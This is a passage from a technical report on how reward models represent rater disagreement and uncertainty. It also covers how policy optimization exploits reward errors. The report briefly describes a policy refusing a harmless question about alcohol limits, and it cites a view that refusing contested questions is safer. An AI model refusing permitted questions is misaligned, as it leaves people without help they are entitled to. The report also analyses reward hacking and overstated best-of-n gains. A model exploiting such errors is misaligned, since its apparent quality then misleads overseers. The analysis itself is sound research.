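At $n = 20$, this is 0.2 for an item that splits raters evenly and about 1.05 for one where 95% of them prefer A, so the contested item looks about five times more certain on the reward scale.

This happens because the Bradley-Terry curve is steep near an even split, so a small change in the margin changes the predicted votes a lot, and twenty votes are enough to estimate the margin fairly well. The curve is much flatter near 95%, where margins of 2.5 and 3.5 predict that 92% and 97% of raters will choose A, and twenty votes can't distinguish those. The slope of the curve is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the predicted share of raters who choose A. *Reviving The Classics* (2025) recommends labeling pairs with a large $p(1-p)$ and a large difference in features, because their labels carry the most information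 about the reward.

On the probability scale the order reverses, because the variance of the predicted share is $p(1-p)/n$, which is largest at an even split. Many researchers use mutual information, which is the entropy of the members' averaged prediction minus the average entropy of their separate predictions. When the differences between members are small, this is about $1/(2n)$ for any $p$.

| Measure of spread, with 20 labels | Raters split 50/50 | 95% prefer A |
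|---|---|---|
| Variance of the margin | 0.20 | 1.05 |
| Variance of the predicted probability | 0.0125 | 0.0024 |
| Mutual information | 0.025 | 0.025 |

So the same labels make the contested item look more certain, less certain or equally certain, depending on the measure. Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026), in *Subjective Risk Decomposition*, argue that these results don't contradict each other, because each measure follows from a choice of loss function. For policy training, the relevant measure is uncertainty on the reward scale, because a penalty subtracts that uncertainty from a reward.

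### What regularization and shared features change

This calculation is an illustration, since it covers one item whose margin can move freely. Even for that item, the fitted margin is sometimes infinite, because when 95% of raters prefer A, a sample of twenty will be unanimous 36% of the time. Real training keeps margins finite by discouraging extreme parameters (regularization) or by stopping early.

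Regularization can reverse the order. Suppose the fit also subtracts $m^2/2$ from the log-likelihood, a moderate pull toward zero, and each member trains on its own twenty labels. The variance of the margin is then about 0.14 for the even split and 0.08 for the lopsided item. The penalty hardly affects margins on the even split, which were already near zero, but it holds every member's margin on the lopsided item to a similar moderate value. Stopping very early has a similar effect. After one small training step from zero, the margin is proportional to the number of votes for A minus half the total, and that number varies most when raters split evenly. The training settings therefore partly determine whether a contested item looks more or less certain on the reward scale.

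Shared features matter more. In the earlier one-feature example, labels on other requests pulled the margin on the parent's request to 1.37, even though its own labels were evenly split. The standard error of that margin is about 0.08, so ensemble members trained on resampled versions of these data would all give margins close to 1.37 and show no sign of the split. A request unlike anything else in the data would get widely spread margins even if all its raters agreed.

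One of the methods in *RewardUQ* removes the influence of the votes entirely. A Bayesian linear head is a single head on frozen features, together with a calculation of how far its weights could plausibly vary. If $z^+$ and $z^-$ are the features of the preferred and rejected responses, the calculation uses the matrix

$$H = \sum w\,(z^+ - z^-)(z^+ - z^-)^\top + \lambda I$$

and gives a response with features $z$ the uncertainty $\sqrt{z^\top H^{-1} z}$. In the full version, $w$ is the model's own estimate of $p(1-p)$ for each pair. Yang and colleagues drop this weight to save computation, as earlier work had done. Without it, exchanging the preferred and rejected responses flips the sign of the difference, and the product stays the same. Ten labels split 5 to 5 and ten unanimous labels on the same pair therefore produce exactly the same uncertainty.

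### When the spread does follow the raters

With only its ten original labels, the margin on the parent's request has a standard error of about 0.63 if nothing else in the data constrains it. Ensemble members trained on different samples would then range from clearly favoring A to clearly favoring B. This spread is a useful warning about the reward, but it can also appear on a rare item where every rater agrees.

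Image datasets with many votes per picture allow a direct check of how often models and raters disagree on the same images. In *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?*, Singh and Pakrashi (2026) fine-tuned eight image classifiers of three types, using a single label per training image. On CIFAR-10H, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, all eight models gave the same answer for 78% of the images that divided raters and 93% of the images on which raters were unanimous. On FER+, where ten people judge the emotion on a face, all eight agreed on 46% of the images that divided raters and 81% of the rest.

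If disagreement among the eight models were used to detect whether raters disagreed, its AUROC would be 0.57 on the photographs and 0.67 on the faces. The faces are the fairer test. The figure for photographs is lower partly because each had 51 raters and a single dissenting vote counted as disagreement, so many of the images labeled divided probably reflect one person's mistake.

In *Interpretable Uncertainty Routing Separating Emotion Ambiguity from Distribution Shift*, Inoshita and Ueno (2026) found a much stronger signal in the same collection of faces. They fine-tuned five complete copies of an image model on majority labels. Mutual information between the members' predictions identified the faces with the most divided votes with an AUROC of 0.86. The average entropy of the members' separate predictions reached 0.90, and a single model trained on the full distribution of votes reached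 0.91.

This is evidence against the idea that ensembles miss rater disagreement. A likely explanation is that an ambiguous face lies near the boundary between two emotions, where small random differences in training change the predicted emotion. It also helps that the ambiguity is visible in the face. A contested response to a behavior specification may look just like an uncontested one until somebody notices that two principles conflict. Inoshita and Ueno also tried varying only the final layer on top of a frozen network, and report that the resulting estimates of model uncertainty were useless. The reward heads described above use a similar shortcut, though they are trained differently.

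An ensemble's spread follows rater disagreement much more directly when its members learn from different raters. In *Dealing with Disagreements*, Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021) trained hate speech and emotion classifiers to predict each annotator's labels, using either a separate model for each annotator or, with less compute, a separate head for each on a shared network. Uncertainty computed from these predictions correlated with annotator disagreement better than traditional uncertainty estimates did on all seven tasks. *ACTOR* (2023) also found a much better correlation with separate annotator heads than with a single head.

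If five members learned from graders who favor explaining the monitoring software and five from graders who favor declining, the two groups' margins would keep opposite signs however much data each member received. The formula for $u$ would stay the same, but $u$ would now mostly measure rater disagreement. It would still include some model uncertainty, because dividing the data by rater gives each member less data. In the hate-speech data, for example, the average annotator had labeled about 4,800 of the 27,665 posts.

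A developer can get a similar result without knowing who gave which label. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) trains an ensemble so that the weighted share of members preferring a response matches the share of annotators who prefer it. The method adds one reward model at a time and fits each to the error left by the previous ones. On the parent's request, if the first model prefers A, it predicts 100% support for A when the true share is 50%, so the next model is pushed toward B.

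On four datasets, including MultiPref and HelpSteer2, ensembles of two to four members matched the raters' vote shares better than the best possible single model. That baseline is weak because the single model has to assign 100% of the vote to one response. On an even split its squared error is 0.25, whereas a Bradley-Terry model that correctly predicts 50% would have an error of zero. The members also don't correspond to real groups of raters, since infinitely many mixtures of opinion can produce the same vote shares.

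### Several questions to one model

Yadav (2026), in *Two Uncertainties Are Not One*, tested another way of producing a spread, in content moderation. The data were 142,658 online comments, each with a known share of raters who found it toxic. An inexpensive commercial classifier, which Yadav anonymizes as System One, gave a probability for each of ten yes-or-no questions about every comment. One question was whether the comment was toxic, six were about particular kinds of toxicity such as threats and insults, and three were about sarcasm, coded language and whether the comment targeted a person.

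The classifier's confidence, measured as how far its main answer was from 50%, did not identify where raters disagreed. When used to detect the quarter of comments with the most divided votes, it had an AUROC of 0.46, slightly worse than guessing. The classifier gave one sarcastic comment a 96% probability of being toxic when 40% of raters had called it toxic. Repeated answers varied by only about one percentage point, so asking again would not have helped.

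The six questions about kinds of toxicity did much better. Yadav averaged the entropy of the six answers, so a comment scored high when several answers were near 50%, and this measure reached an AUROC of 0.75. (Yadav calls it a spread, although it doesn't compare the answers with one another.) The result depended heavily on which questions were used. The three about sarcasm, coded language and targets reached only 0.52, and every set of three drawn from the other six did better. On hate-speech data from another platform, the six-question measure also fell to 0.52.

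For two classifiers built for moderation, confidence detected disagreement better than the sub-questions did. On 435 comments that all the models had scored, the confidence of Google's Perspective scored 0.75 at this task, and that of one version of Detoxify, an open classifier, scored 0.77. Both had trained on this dataset, which probably helped, since a version of Detoxify trained on other comments reached only 0.65. System One's confidence scored 0.56 on this small sample, so the exact size of its failure depends on the comments tested.

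The signal that best identified disagreement among raters was a poor guide to mistakes with high penalties. Yadav set the penalty at 5 for leaving up a toxic comment, 1 for removing a harmless one, and 0.5 for sending a comment to a person for review. If raters split evenly on a comment, removing it has an average penalty of 0.5, the same as human review, so review has no advantage. Review helps most when about one in six raters finds the comment toxic, because leaving it up and removing it then each have an average penalty of about 0.83.

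Choosing comments for review by the classifier's own confidence gave an average cost score of 0.504, where lower is better, compared with 0.542 for the sub-question measure and 0.546 for random choice. Confidence did best largely by luck, because System One overstates toxicity so much that a prediction of 50% corresponds to about 24% of raters, which is near the one-in-six threshold. Ranking comments by their corrected distance from that threshold did equally well.

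Yadav tested moderation classifiers, not reward models, and asked one model several questions instead of training several models. The nearest equivalent for a behavior specification would be to ask a judge separately about each principle involved, such as whether response B protects the teenager's privacy and whether it helps the parent. The failure on the second dataset is a reason to check such questions against real votes before relying on them.

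### A comparison that leaves out the raters

*RewardUQ* systematically compares uncertainty methods for reward models. Yang and colleagues tested ensembles of small heads, ensembles of adapters, the Bayesian linear head, and dropout, which switches off random parts of one model on each pass and treats the varying outputs as an ensemble. They trained on three preference datasets of about 62,000 to 273,000 pairs and evaluated on RewardBench, a benchmark in which one response in each pair counts as correct. Their main score rises with confident correct predictions and falls with confident wrong ones.

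The Bayesian linear head scored highest in most settings but fell behind the small-head ensemble when both were trained on UltraFeedback, one of the three datasets. The starting model mattered more than the method. Methods that keep the language model frozen did much better when it had already been tuned as a reward model, and worse than adapters and dropout when it hadn't. Predicted preference probabilities were fairly accurate, and *RewardUQ* reports an average calibration error below 0.10 for every method and configuration.

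These results can't show whether uncertainty rises where several raters would split, because every pair in the comparison has one recorded winner. Yang and colleagues also assume that the reward itself doesn't vary between raters. In their statistical model, all randomness in the labels comes from the Bradley-Terry formula, and only limited data makes the reward uncertain.

Their definition of confidence would also hide the difference between disagreement among raters and a lack of data. They draw an interval around each response's reward and call a prediction unconfident if the two intervals overlap. Suppose an ensemble has learned from thousands of evenly split votes that A and B deserve the same reward. The intervals are tiny but still overlap, so the prediction counts as unconfident. A pair with a large margin also counts as unconfident if its intervals are wide enough to overlap because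 the training data contained almost nothing like it. More labels would settle only the second case.

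## Can a reward model be trained to predict how much raters will disagree?

A developer can use raters' choices to train a single reward model that outputs both a reward and a spread for each response, instead of training ensemble members on different raters. The spread describes how differently people value a response, so it should remain no matter how many labels the developer collects.

### How ordinary training combines hidden differences

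*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that influences a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the rater's identity or the instructions the rater followed. For the parent's request, the reward model receives the prompt and the responses, but no information about whether a rater started from the rule on good intentions or from the teenager's privacy.

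When raters disagree, Bradley-Terry training provably ranks responses by their Borda count, a quantity from voting theory. A response's Borda count is the share of raters who prefer it to another response, averaged over all the other responses. The proof assumes that data is unlimited, that every pair is compared equally often, and that the model can give each response any reward.

Under this rule, adding a third response can give two responses different rewards even though graders are evenly split between them. Suppose the ten graders also judge response C, a one-line refusal with no advice. The five who prefer A, which explains the software, rank B, the refusal with advice, second and C last. The five who prefer B rank C second and A last. The graders still split 5 to 5 between A and B, and also between A and C, but all ten prefer B to C. The Borda counts are 75% for B, 50% for A and 25%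 for C.

The best-fitting reward for B is 0.76 higher than for A. With $\beta = 0.1$ and a reference model that writes A and B equally often, the optimal policy is about 1,900 times as likely to produce B as A, even though the graders are tied between them. The rule also gives graders a reason to vote dishonestly. If the five who favor A claimed to prefer C to B, every pair would split evenly and B's advantage would disappear.

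Borda count also leaves out how much is at stake for each rater. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-advice chatbot whose feedback comes mostly from high-income students. These students mildly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students, so training teaches the chatbot to mention it less, which greatly harms the students who need it. Even unlimited comparisons can't always show which response has the higher average value to raters.

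### A reward with a spread

Distributional preference learning replaces the single reward with a distribution over the values that different raters might assign. In the Gaussian version, the model outputs a mean $r$ and a standard deviation $s$ for each response. The probability that a randomly chosen rater prefers A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \Phi\left(\frac{r_A - r_B}{\sqrt{s_A^2 + s_B^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. Unlike the Bradley-Terry model that *RewardUQ* adopts, this one lets the reward itself vary between raters.

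This extra freedom helps with the three responses above. For example, the Gaussian model could give B a mean of 1 and C a mean of −1, each with a standard deviation of 0.5, and A a mean of 0 with a standard deviation of 10.

| Share preferring the first response | Graders | Bradley-Terry fit | Gaussian model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 50% | 32% | 46% |
| A against C | 50% | 68% | 54% |
| B against C | 100% | 82% | 99.8% |

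Response A needs the large standard deviation because half the graders ranked it first and half ranked it last. The model can learn this only because graders also compared A with C. If the data contained only the tied votes on A and B, equal means would fit them perfectly with any standard deviations, since $\Phi(0)$ is always 1/2.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the method on HH-RLHF, a public dataset in which some raters chose the more helpful response and others the more harmless one. They trained the model on both kinds of comparison without telling it which criterion the rater had used. They then computed $r^2$, the share of the variation in value that comes from differences between responses rather than from hidden context. For the Gaussian version, $r^2$ was 0.89 on the helpfulness data, 0.77 on the harmlessness data and 0.53 on the two combined, so the model detected the conflict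 between the two criteria.

They also scored pairs of responses to jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data preferred the harmful response in 25.1% of pairs. Both distributional models did worse when ranking responses by the mean of the predicted values, at 30.5% for the Gaussian model and 32.1% for the categorical model, which assigns a probability to each of several evenly spaced scores. Ranking by the 1st percentile instead cut these rates to 20.3% and 13.4%. The Gaussian model became two percentage points less accurate at judging helpfulness, and the categorical model's accuracy didn't change.

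The predicted spread was therefore informative about the conflict, at least for scoring responses, since the experiment trained no policy. Two sets of written instructions produce more consistent disagreement than different readings of one specification. Helpfulness and harmlessness raters disagree in the same way across thousands of prompts, so a model can learn the pattern even when each pair of responses has only one label.

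### Why comparisons cannot fix the variance

Suppose A has a mean of 1, B has a mean of 0, and both have a standard deviation of 1. The formula gives $\Phi(1/\sqrt{2})$, or 76%. If all the means and standard deviations are ten times larger, the numerator is 10, the denominator is 14.1, and the prediction is still 76%. Fang and colleagues prove that multiplying every mean and standard deviation in the model by the same positive constant, or adding the same constant to every mean, leaves every preference probability unchanged.

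A single constant for the whole model would do little harm, because it would leave the order of the standard deviations unchanged. But raters only compare responses to the same prompt, so the same algebra allows a different constant for each prompt. The standard deviations on the parent's request could be ten times those on a request for a recipe, or a tenth of them, and both would fit the raters' votes equally well. In practice, using one network for all prompts limits this freedom, but the limit comes from the network's design and not from the votes. A developer who wants to find contested prompts therefore can't rely on the votes alone to determine how standard deviations compare between prompts.

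### Finding the spread from two thresholds

Fang and colleagues solve this problem with labels on individual responses. Each label records whether a response's value exceeds a low threshold $\tau_1$ and whether it exceeds a high threshold $\tau_2$, which amounts to grading the response as bad, middling or good. If $q_1$ and $q_2$ are the probabilities of exceeding the two thresholds, then $q_k = \Phi((r - \tau_k)/s)$. Writing $z_k = \Phi^{-1}(q_k)$ gives two equations in two unknowns, with the solution

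$$s = \frac{\tau_2 - \tau_1}{z_1 - z_2}, \qquad r = \tau_1 + s\,z_1$$

Suppose the thresholds are −1 and 1. If 69% of raters would place response A above the low threshold and 31% would place it above the high one, then $z_1 = 0.5$ and $z_2 = -0.5$. The standard deviation is then $s = 2/1 = 2$ and the mean is $r = -1 + 2 \times 0.5 = 0$. If the shares for response B are about 98% and 2%, then $z_1$ and $z_2$ are about 2 and −2, which gives $s = 0.5$ and again $r = 0$. Because the means are equal, we would expect raters to split evenly between A and B, but we can also tell from the thresholds that the standard deviation for A is four times as large. Every prompt uses the same thresholds, so standard deviations can be compared between prompts.

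A Gaussian has only one peak, so the method handles complete polarization badly. If half the raters find A bad and half find it good, both probabilities are 50% and the formula for $s$ divides by zero. At 51% and 49%, it gives a standard deviation of about 40.

In simulations where the true values were known, the two-threshold model recovered both the means and the standard deviations. It still outperformed a plain Gaussian model when the researchers corrupted 40% of the threshold labels. But the simulated threshold labels and votes came from the same opinions, which isn't the case in the experiments on real data.

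### Whose disagreement the thresholds measure

Preference datasets rarely include grades for individual responses, so Fang and colleagues generated the threshold labels automatically. One set of labels came from a public Skywork reward model, and two came from DeepSeek language models acting as judges. The judges scored each response on six qualities, such as factual correctness and safety, and the researchers combined the scores. They set the thresholds at the 25th and 75th percentiles.

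A reward model always gives the same response the same score, and the judges ran at temperature zero, which removes most of the randomness from their answers. Each response therefore has essentially one possible threshold label. The labels vary only between responses, including some that the network represents similarly, so the learned variance may reflect how hard the automatic scorer is to predict. The human votes still influence the variance, but they can't correct its scale.

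The researchers also discarded pairs with tied votes, so they would have excluded the parent's request, with its 5 to 5 split, from training. One of the four datasets, PersonalLLM, used ten reward models as raters.

The table shows accuracy after training on MultiPref. PPE-P is a benchmark of human preferences. The last row gives the accuracy of the judge that supplied the threshold labels.

| Reward model | RewardBench, 3B | PPE-P, 3B | RewardBench, 8B | PPE-P, 8B |
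|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, vote shares | 71.7% | 59.3% | 72.6% | 60.4% |
| Bradley-Terry, majority votes | 75.9% | 57.1% | 69.0% | 59.9% |
| Plain Gaussian | 73.2% | 57.7% | 78.3% | 60.9% |
| Two thresholds, DeepSeek Flash labels | 80.4% | 58.2% | 83.1% | 61.0% |
| DeepSeek Flash itself | 81.7% | 57.6% | 81.7% | 57.6% |

With Skywork's labels, the 3-billion-parameter model reached 82.1% on RewardBench, over ten points above the ordinary model trained on vote shares, but the ordinary model was the most accurate on PPE-P. At 8 billion parameters, the two-threshold models led on both benchmarks, though the best of them beat the ordinary model by only 0.9 points on PPE-P. Among 8-billion-parameter models trained on HelpSteer2 instead, the plain Gaussian model scored 88.2% on RewardBench, ahead of two of the three two-threshold models.

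Part of the gain on RewardBench may come from the information in Skywork's labels, since Skywork itself scores 93.1% there and none of the competing models received its labels. Training an ordinary reward model with the same labels as an additional target would separate the effect of this extra information from that of a well-defined variance.

Fang and colleagues then used the reward models to choose among up to 64 responses and scored the choices with a separate gold reward model. Ranking by a lower quantile of the predicted values, which favors responses with a small spread, selected responses with higher gold reward. In PPO training, the two-threshold models stayed stable, while the plain Gaussian model and the model trained on majority votes quickly degraded, so predicting a variance did not by itself prevent degradation. The gold reward was a single score from one model, so these results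 show better average quality as measured by that model, but not what happened on items where people disagree.

### Several reward functions instead of one spread

The pairwise calibrated ensembles of Halpern and colleagues avoid the problem of scale altogether. If member $j$ has weight $\alpha_j$ and gives a response the reward $r_j$, the ensemble's predicted share of raters who prefer A is

$$\hat p(A \succ B) = \sum_j \alpha_j\,\mathbf{1}[\,r_j(A) > r_j(B)\,]$$

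where the indicator $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 if the member prefers A and 0 otherwise. Only the order of each member's rewards counts, so multiplying them by ten has no effect. Calibration means that $\hat p$ matches the true share, so on the parent's request members holding half the total weight should prefer A.

The number of members this requires depends on the desired accuracy, not on the number of raters. Halpern and colleagues prove that the number needed for an average squared error of $\varepsilon$ is at most proportional to $1/\varepsilon$. For example, if each member copies the preferences of one randomly chosen rater, the expected squared error with $k$ members is $p(1-p)/k$, where $p$ is the share of raters who prefer a given response in the pair. This is at most $1/(4k)$, so 25 members are enough for an expected squared error of 0.01, or an error of about ten percentage points on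 a typical pair.

Finding a perfectly calibrated ensemble is computationally intractable in general, even with a single prompt and exact vote shares. Halpern and colleagues' stepwise training only approximates one, and in their experiments the gains tapered off at around six members. Having few votes per item also makes the result harder to check. With four raters per pair, as in MultiPref, the observed vote share on an evenly split item has a variance of 0.0625, so even a perfect ensemble would appear to have that much squared error on average.

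Knowing how raters split on every pair of responses does not fully determine how they disagree. Suppose half the raters rank three responses A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. Raters split evenly on every pair, and nobody puts B first. If the rankings were spread equally over all six possible orders, raters would still split evenly on every pair, but a third of them would put B first. Asking each rater to choose the best of the three would distinguish the two cases. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) proves a related result for rewards that vary jointly between raters: choices among three responses determine the rewards' means and covariances once a convention fixes their level and scale.

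Halpern and colleagues intend each member to be used to train a separate policy, so that a system can offer several answers, let the user choose one, or sample among them in proportion to the weights. They warn that on highly contested or sensitive issues, a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer than an answer that mirrors the population's views.

### What the variance represents in PURM and PRISM

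Pairwise calibration and soft labels need several votes per item, which most datasets lack. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) presents PURM, which needs only pairs with one recorded winner. PURM predicts a mean and a standard deviation for each response's reward, then averages the Bradley-Terry probability over the two responses' reward distributions. During training, the standard deviations shrink when the recorded winner has the higher mean and grow when the loser does.

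Conflicting labels should therefore raise the variance, but they don't determine it. If raters split 7 to 3 on one pair, a margin of 0.85 with no variance fits the votes exactly. So does a margin of about 1.4 with a standard deviation of 2 on the difference between the rewards. The solution the model reaches depends on other items and on the details of training.

Sun and colleagues don't use this standard deviation as their measure of uncertainty. They use the average overlap between a response's reward distribution and those of many other responses, where the overlap of two distributions is

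$$\mathrm{BC} = \sqrt{\frac{2 s_1 s_2}{s_1^2 + s_2^2}}\;\exp\left(-\frac{(r_1 - r_2)^2}{4(s_1^2 + s_2^2)}\right)$$

This measure can rank a divisive response as less uncertain than an ordinary one. Suppose a typical response has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Another response with the same mean and standard deviation has an overlap of 1 with it. A divisive response with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 3 has an overlap of 0.77, so it counts as less uncertain. A response with a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 1 has an overlap of 0.14, so it counts as the most certain of the three, even if its high mean is an error. The ordinary and divisive responses can switch order when other responses' means vary widely.

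To test whether PURM detects disagreement, Sun and colleagues randomly reversed a fraction of the training labels. Average uncertainty rose as the fraction approached one half and then fell, while two other uncertainty methods showed no such pattern. PURM's uncertainty therefore responds to noise in a whole dataset. But random reversals also pull all the mean rewards together, which increases the overlap between the reward distributions, and so the uncertainty, even if no standard deviation changes. The test can't show whether uncertainty would be higher on the contested items in a dataset where most items are clear. PURM's uncertainty was also higher on unfamiliar material such as legal questions and Japanese text, so a high value could mean either disagreement or a lack of data.

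PURM nevertheless did well in PPO training. With its overlap measure as a penalty, the policy beat GPT-4o in up to 54.7% of comparisons scored by an AI judge, compared with 49.1% for a policy trained on an ordinary reward model. Its win rate peaked after 960 steps, while the other policy's peaked after 640. Penalizing the standard deviation directly worked less well. In one example, the policy trained on the ordinary reward model refused to say how much alcohol a person can drink per day, while the policy trained with PURM answered.

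*PRISM* (Zhou, Ni and colleagues, 2026) describes a reward model designed to represent disagreement and uncertainty separately. The paper is unrelated to the PRISM dataset of annotators' ratings. The model has several output heads, called experts, and each predicts a mean and a standard deviation. Differences between the experts' means represent conflicting preferences, such as humor against safety. Each expert's standard deviation represents what Zhou and colleagues call epistemic uncertainty. On the parent's request, one expert might score A highly and another might score B highly, each with a small standard deviation.

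PRISM first trains its experts on ordinary pairs, each with one recorded winner. An expert with a large standard deviation on a pair learns little from it, so the experts specialize in different kinds of preference. The experts then stay fixed while a router learns how to weight them for each prompt, partly from a small set of examples labeled with the criterion that applies. Unlike PURM, PRISM therefore needs some information about the source of a conflict.

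The standard deviations in PRISM don't match this report's definition of model uncertainty. Zhou and colleagues' derivation shows that an expert's standard deviation rises when labels conflict with its predictions, and collecting more labels with the same conflict wouldn't lower it. Their definition of uncertainty also includes raters' weak convictions about ambiguous cases. The standard deviation does respond to novelty, averaging 25% higher on an unfamiliar benchmark than on familiar data, but disagreement that the experts fail to separate will also raise it.

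Zhou and colleagues also simulated the conflicts in this experiment, by combining datasets that judge responses by different attributes, such as humor and factual accuracy, instead of collecting several people's votes on the same item. On one dataset where the preferred response depends on the stated criterion, PRISM predicted 83.2% of choices correctly, compared with 65.9% for a single Bradley-Terry model and 82.2% for an earlier mixture model that used the same kinds of labels. Most of the improvement therefore came from using several experts and information about context, which the earlier model also did.

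Zhou and colleagues also trained three policies with GRPO. Under the single Bradley-Terry reward, the win rate peaked early and then collapsed, while the full PRISM reward remained stable. On the Arena-Hard benchmark, the full reward scored 0.4 to 1.0 points higher than a version that used only the experts' weighted means. The variance may not explain all of that difference, because the full reward is also capped. It is the probability of beating a baseline response, so it can't exceed 1 however extreme the means become.

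### Checks against repeated ratings

A model that predicts a distribution of ratings can represent two groups of raters who disagree without a router. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) treats the distribution's variance as a measure of the model's confidence and separate peaks as a sign that annotators disagree. But a wide distribution can also come from raters whose scores are spread out rather than split into groups, so its shape is evidence of disagreement only if it matches ratings from several people.

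*Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) checks this on HelpSteer2, using the individual ratings of each response. Its reward model predicted a distribution with several peaks more often when raters disagreed more. This agrees with the modest success of such models in *Diverging Preferences*.

Research on other kinds of rating suggests that models typically predict disagreement with moderate accuracy. In *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026), the correlation between predicted and actual variance ranged from about 0.3 to 0.45 across three datasets. Models that predicted the full distribution of ratings often did better than models trained to predict the variance directly, because the latter can overfit the noise in a variance computed from only a few people's ratings.

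*Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (Bisharat, Skees and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of predicting how five raters would grade the severity of cyberbullying in 9,553 comments. A classifier trained on the distributions of the raters' labels and then calibrated predicted their votes better than calibrated classifiers that never used those distributions. One of the latter put most of its probability on a single grade for comments that divided the raters.

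Small panels also limit how high these scores can be. If 80% of all raters would give an item the same label, a panel of five will be unanimous about a third of the time, and in those cases a model that correctly predicts some disagreement will appear to be wrong.

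## Why might optimization concentrate on contested items?

If a reward model makes larger errors on contested items, it seems natural to expect training to concentrate on those items and exploit the errors. This expectation combines two claims that need different support. The first is that, for a given prompt, the policy moves toward responses that the reward model scores too highly. The second is that contested prompts supply more of the training signal than settled ones.

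Overestimating some responses to a prompt can't explain why optimization would concentrate on particular prompts. In the objective that Liu and colleagues describe, prompts come from a fixed distribution and the policy controls only the responses. If the reward model greatly overrates one answer to the parent's request, the policy will give that answer more often, but the request won't come up more often in training. Whether hacking is more common on ambiguous inputs has to be measured, but the mechanisms below show when to expect it.

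### Picking the best of several responses

Suppose the policy writes 16 responses of equal quality, and each reward is the true quality plus an independent, normally distributed error. The largest of the 16 errors averages about 1.77 standard deviations. The top-scoring response therefore looks 0.35 better than average if the standard deviation is 0.2, and 1.77 better if it is 1, although the true gain is zero in both cases.

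This is the winner's curse, or optimizer's curse. *Valuing Winners* (2026), a paper on randomized experiments, explains it through Jensen's inequality, which implies that the highest of several estimates is, on average, at least as high as the best true value, even when each estimate is right on average.

Real responses differ in quality, so selection usually achieves something. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for how much the winning score overstates the truth. It multiplies the share of the variance in scores that comes from error, the standard deviation of the scores, and the expected maximum of that many standard normal draws. If true quality has a standard deviation of 1, picking the best of 16 gives these results:

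| Standard deviation of reward error | Apparent gain | True gain | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.80 | 1.73 | 0.07 |
| 1 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.25 |

With the larger error, the apparent gain is higher and the true gain is lower, so a developer who looked only at the rewards would think selection had worked better.

Rater disagreement alone doesn't make optimization concentrate on contested items. Suppose the developer's target is the share of all competent graders who would approve a response, and that share is 50% for each of 16 responses. A reward model that has learned the shares exactly gives every response the same score, so selecting the highest-scoring one produces no apparent gain. Now suppose each response is instead scored by one randomly drawn grader, as a pass (1) or a fail (0). The highest score is almost certainly 1, an apparent gain of 0.5. With ten graders per response,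 the apparent gain falls to about 0.27, and with a thousand it falls to about 0.03. It falls because more graders reduce the error in estimating the average, even though graders remain equally divided.

A reward can be right about one target and wrong about another. Suppose the target is how the people who wrote the specification would rule on the parent's request, and they would rule for declining (response B). A reward that perfectly reflects an even split among graders then overrates explaining the software (response A), and adding more graders wouldn't correct that. Any claim that optimization exploits an overestimate on a contested item therefore has to specify what the reward was supposed to estimate.

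### Which errors affect training

Best-of-n looks at every response it draws, however unusual. Gradient training is more selective, as Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, show by working out which responses gain probability. Each response has a logit, which is its unnormalized log-probability. In their simplest case, where training on one response does not directly move the logit of another, the logit of response $y$ changes at the rate

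$$\pi(y)\,\big[r(y) - \bar r\,\big]$$

where $\pi(y)$ is the response's current probability and $\bar r$ is the policy's average reward. The logit rises only if the response scores above average, and it rises slowly if the response is rare.

Many reward errors are harmless. If the average reward is 0, scoring a terrible response at −0.5 instead of −1 will not usually make the policy produce it. An error on a response that the policy almost never writes also has little effect, at least over a limited period of training. The familiar harmful error is scoring a bad response above the best one. Scoring a bad response above average but below the best can also do harm if the response is common, because the policy may come to favor it and stop improving.

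Some reward errors even help training. Shang and colleagues simulated a case in which the best response had a reward of 1, a mediocre one had 0.8, and all others had −1. Trained on these correct rewards, the policy first put most of its probability on the mediocre response and stagnated. When they wrongly scored the mediocre response at −1, the policy moved directly to the best one. They also prove that the delay under correct rewards can be arbitrarily long if the policy's initial probability of giving the best response is low enough.

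Contested responses are likely candidates for this kind of stalling, because averaging the grades of divided graders gives a reward in the middle of the scale. Suppose all ten graders would approve a response D to the parent's request, perhaps one suggesting parental controls that the parent sets up openly with the teenager. D has a reward of 1, A has 0.5 and everything else has 0. If the policy writes A 60% of the time and D 1% of the time, the average reward is 0.31. The logit of A then rises at a rate of 0.6 × 0.19, or 0.114, about 17 times as fast as that of D, which rises at 0.01 × 0.69, or 0.007. The probability of D falls at first, and the policy could spend a long time giving an answer that half the graders reject, even though every reward is correct. If the model represents A and D similarly, learning A may also raise the probability of D, which may prevent the problem.

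Shang and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B, with GRPO to satisfy two formatting constraints at once. Giving half credit for each constraint could lead the policy to learn only the one that was easier at the start, while rewarding only responses that satisfied both could teach it both. When the two constraints were about equally easy at the start, either reward tended to work well.

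The proofs cover a single prompt, a simplified policy and exact gradients, so Shang and colleagues also tested whether the theory helps in choosing reward models. They modified the ordinary accuracy score to ignore a wrong ranking if the rejected responses all score below the policy's average. They then trained four language models against each of 13 reward models. The modified score usually predicted the improvement in gold reward better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlation stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. Giving less weight to improbable responses didn't consistently help. This account of errors doesn't explain most of what makes one reward model better for training than another.

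### How much signal each prompt supplies

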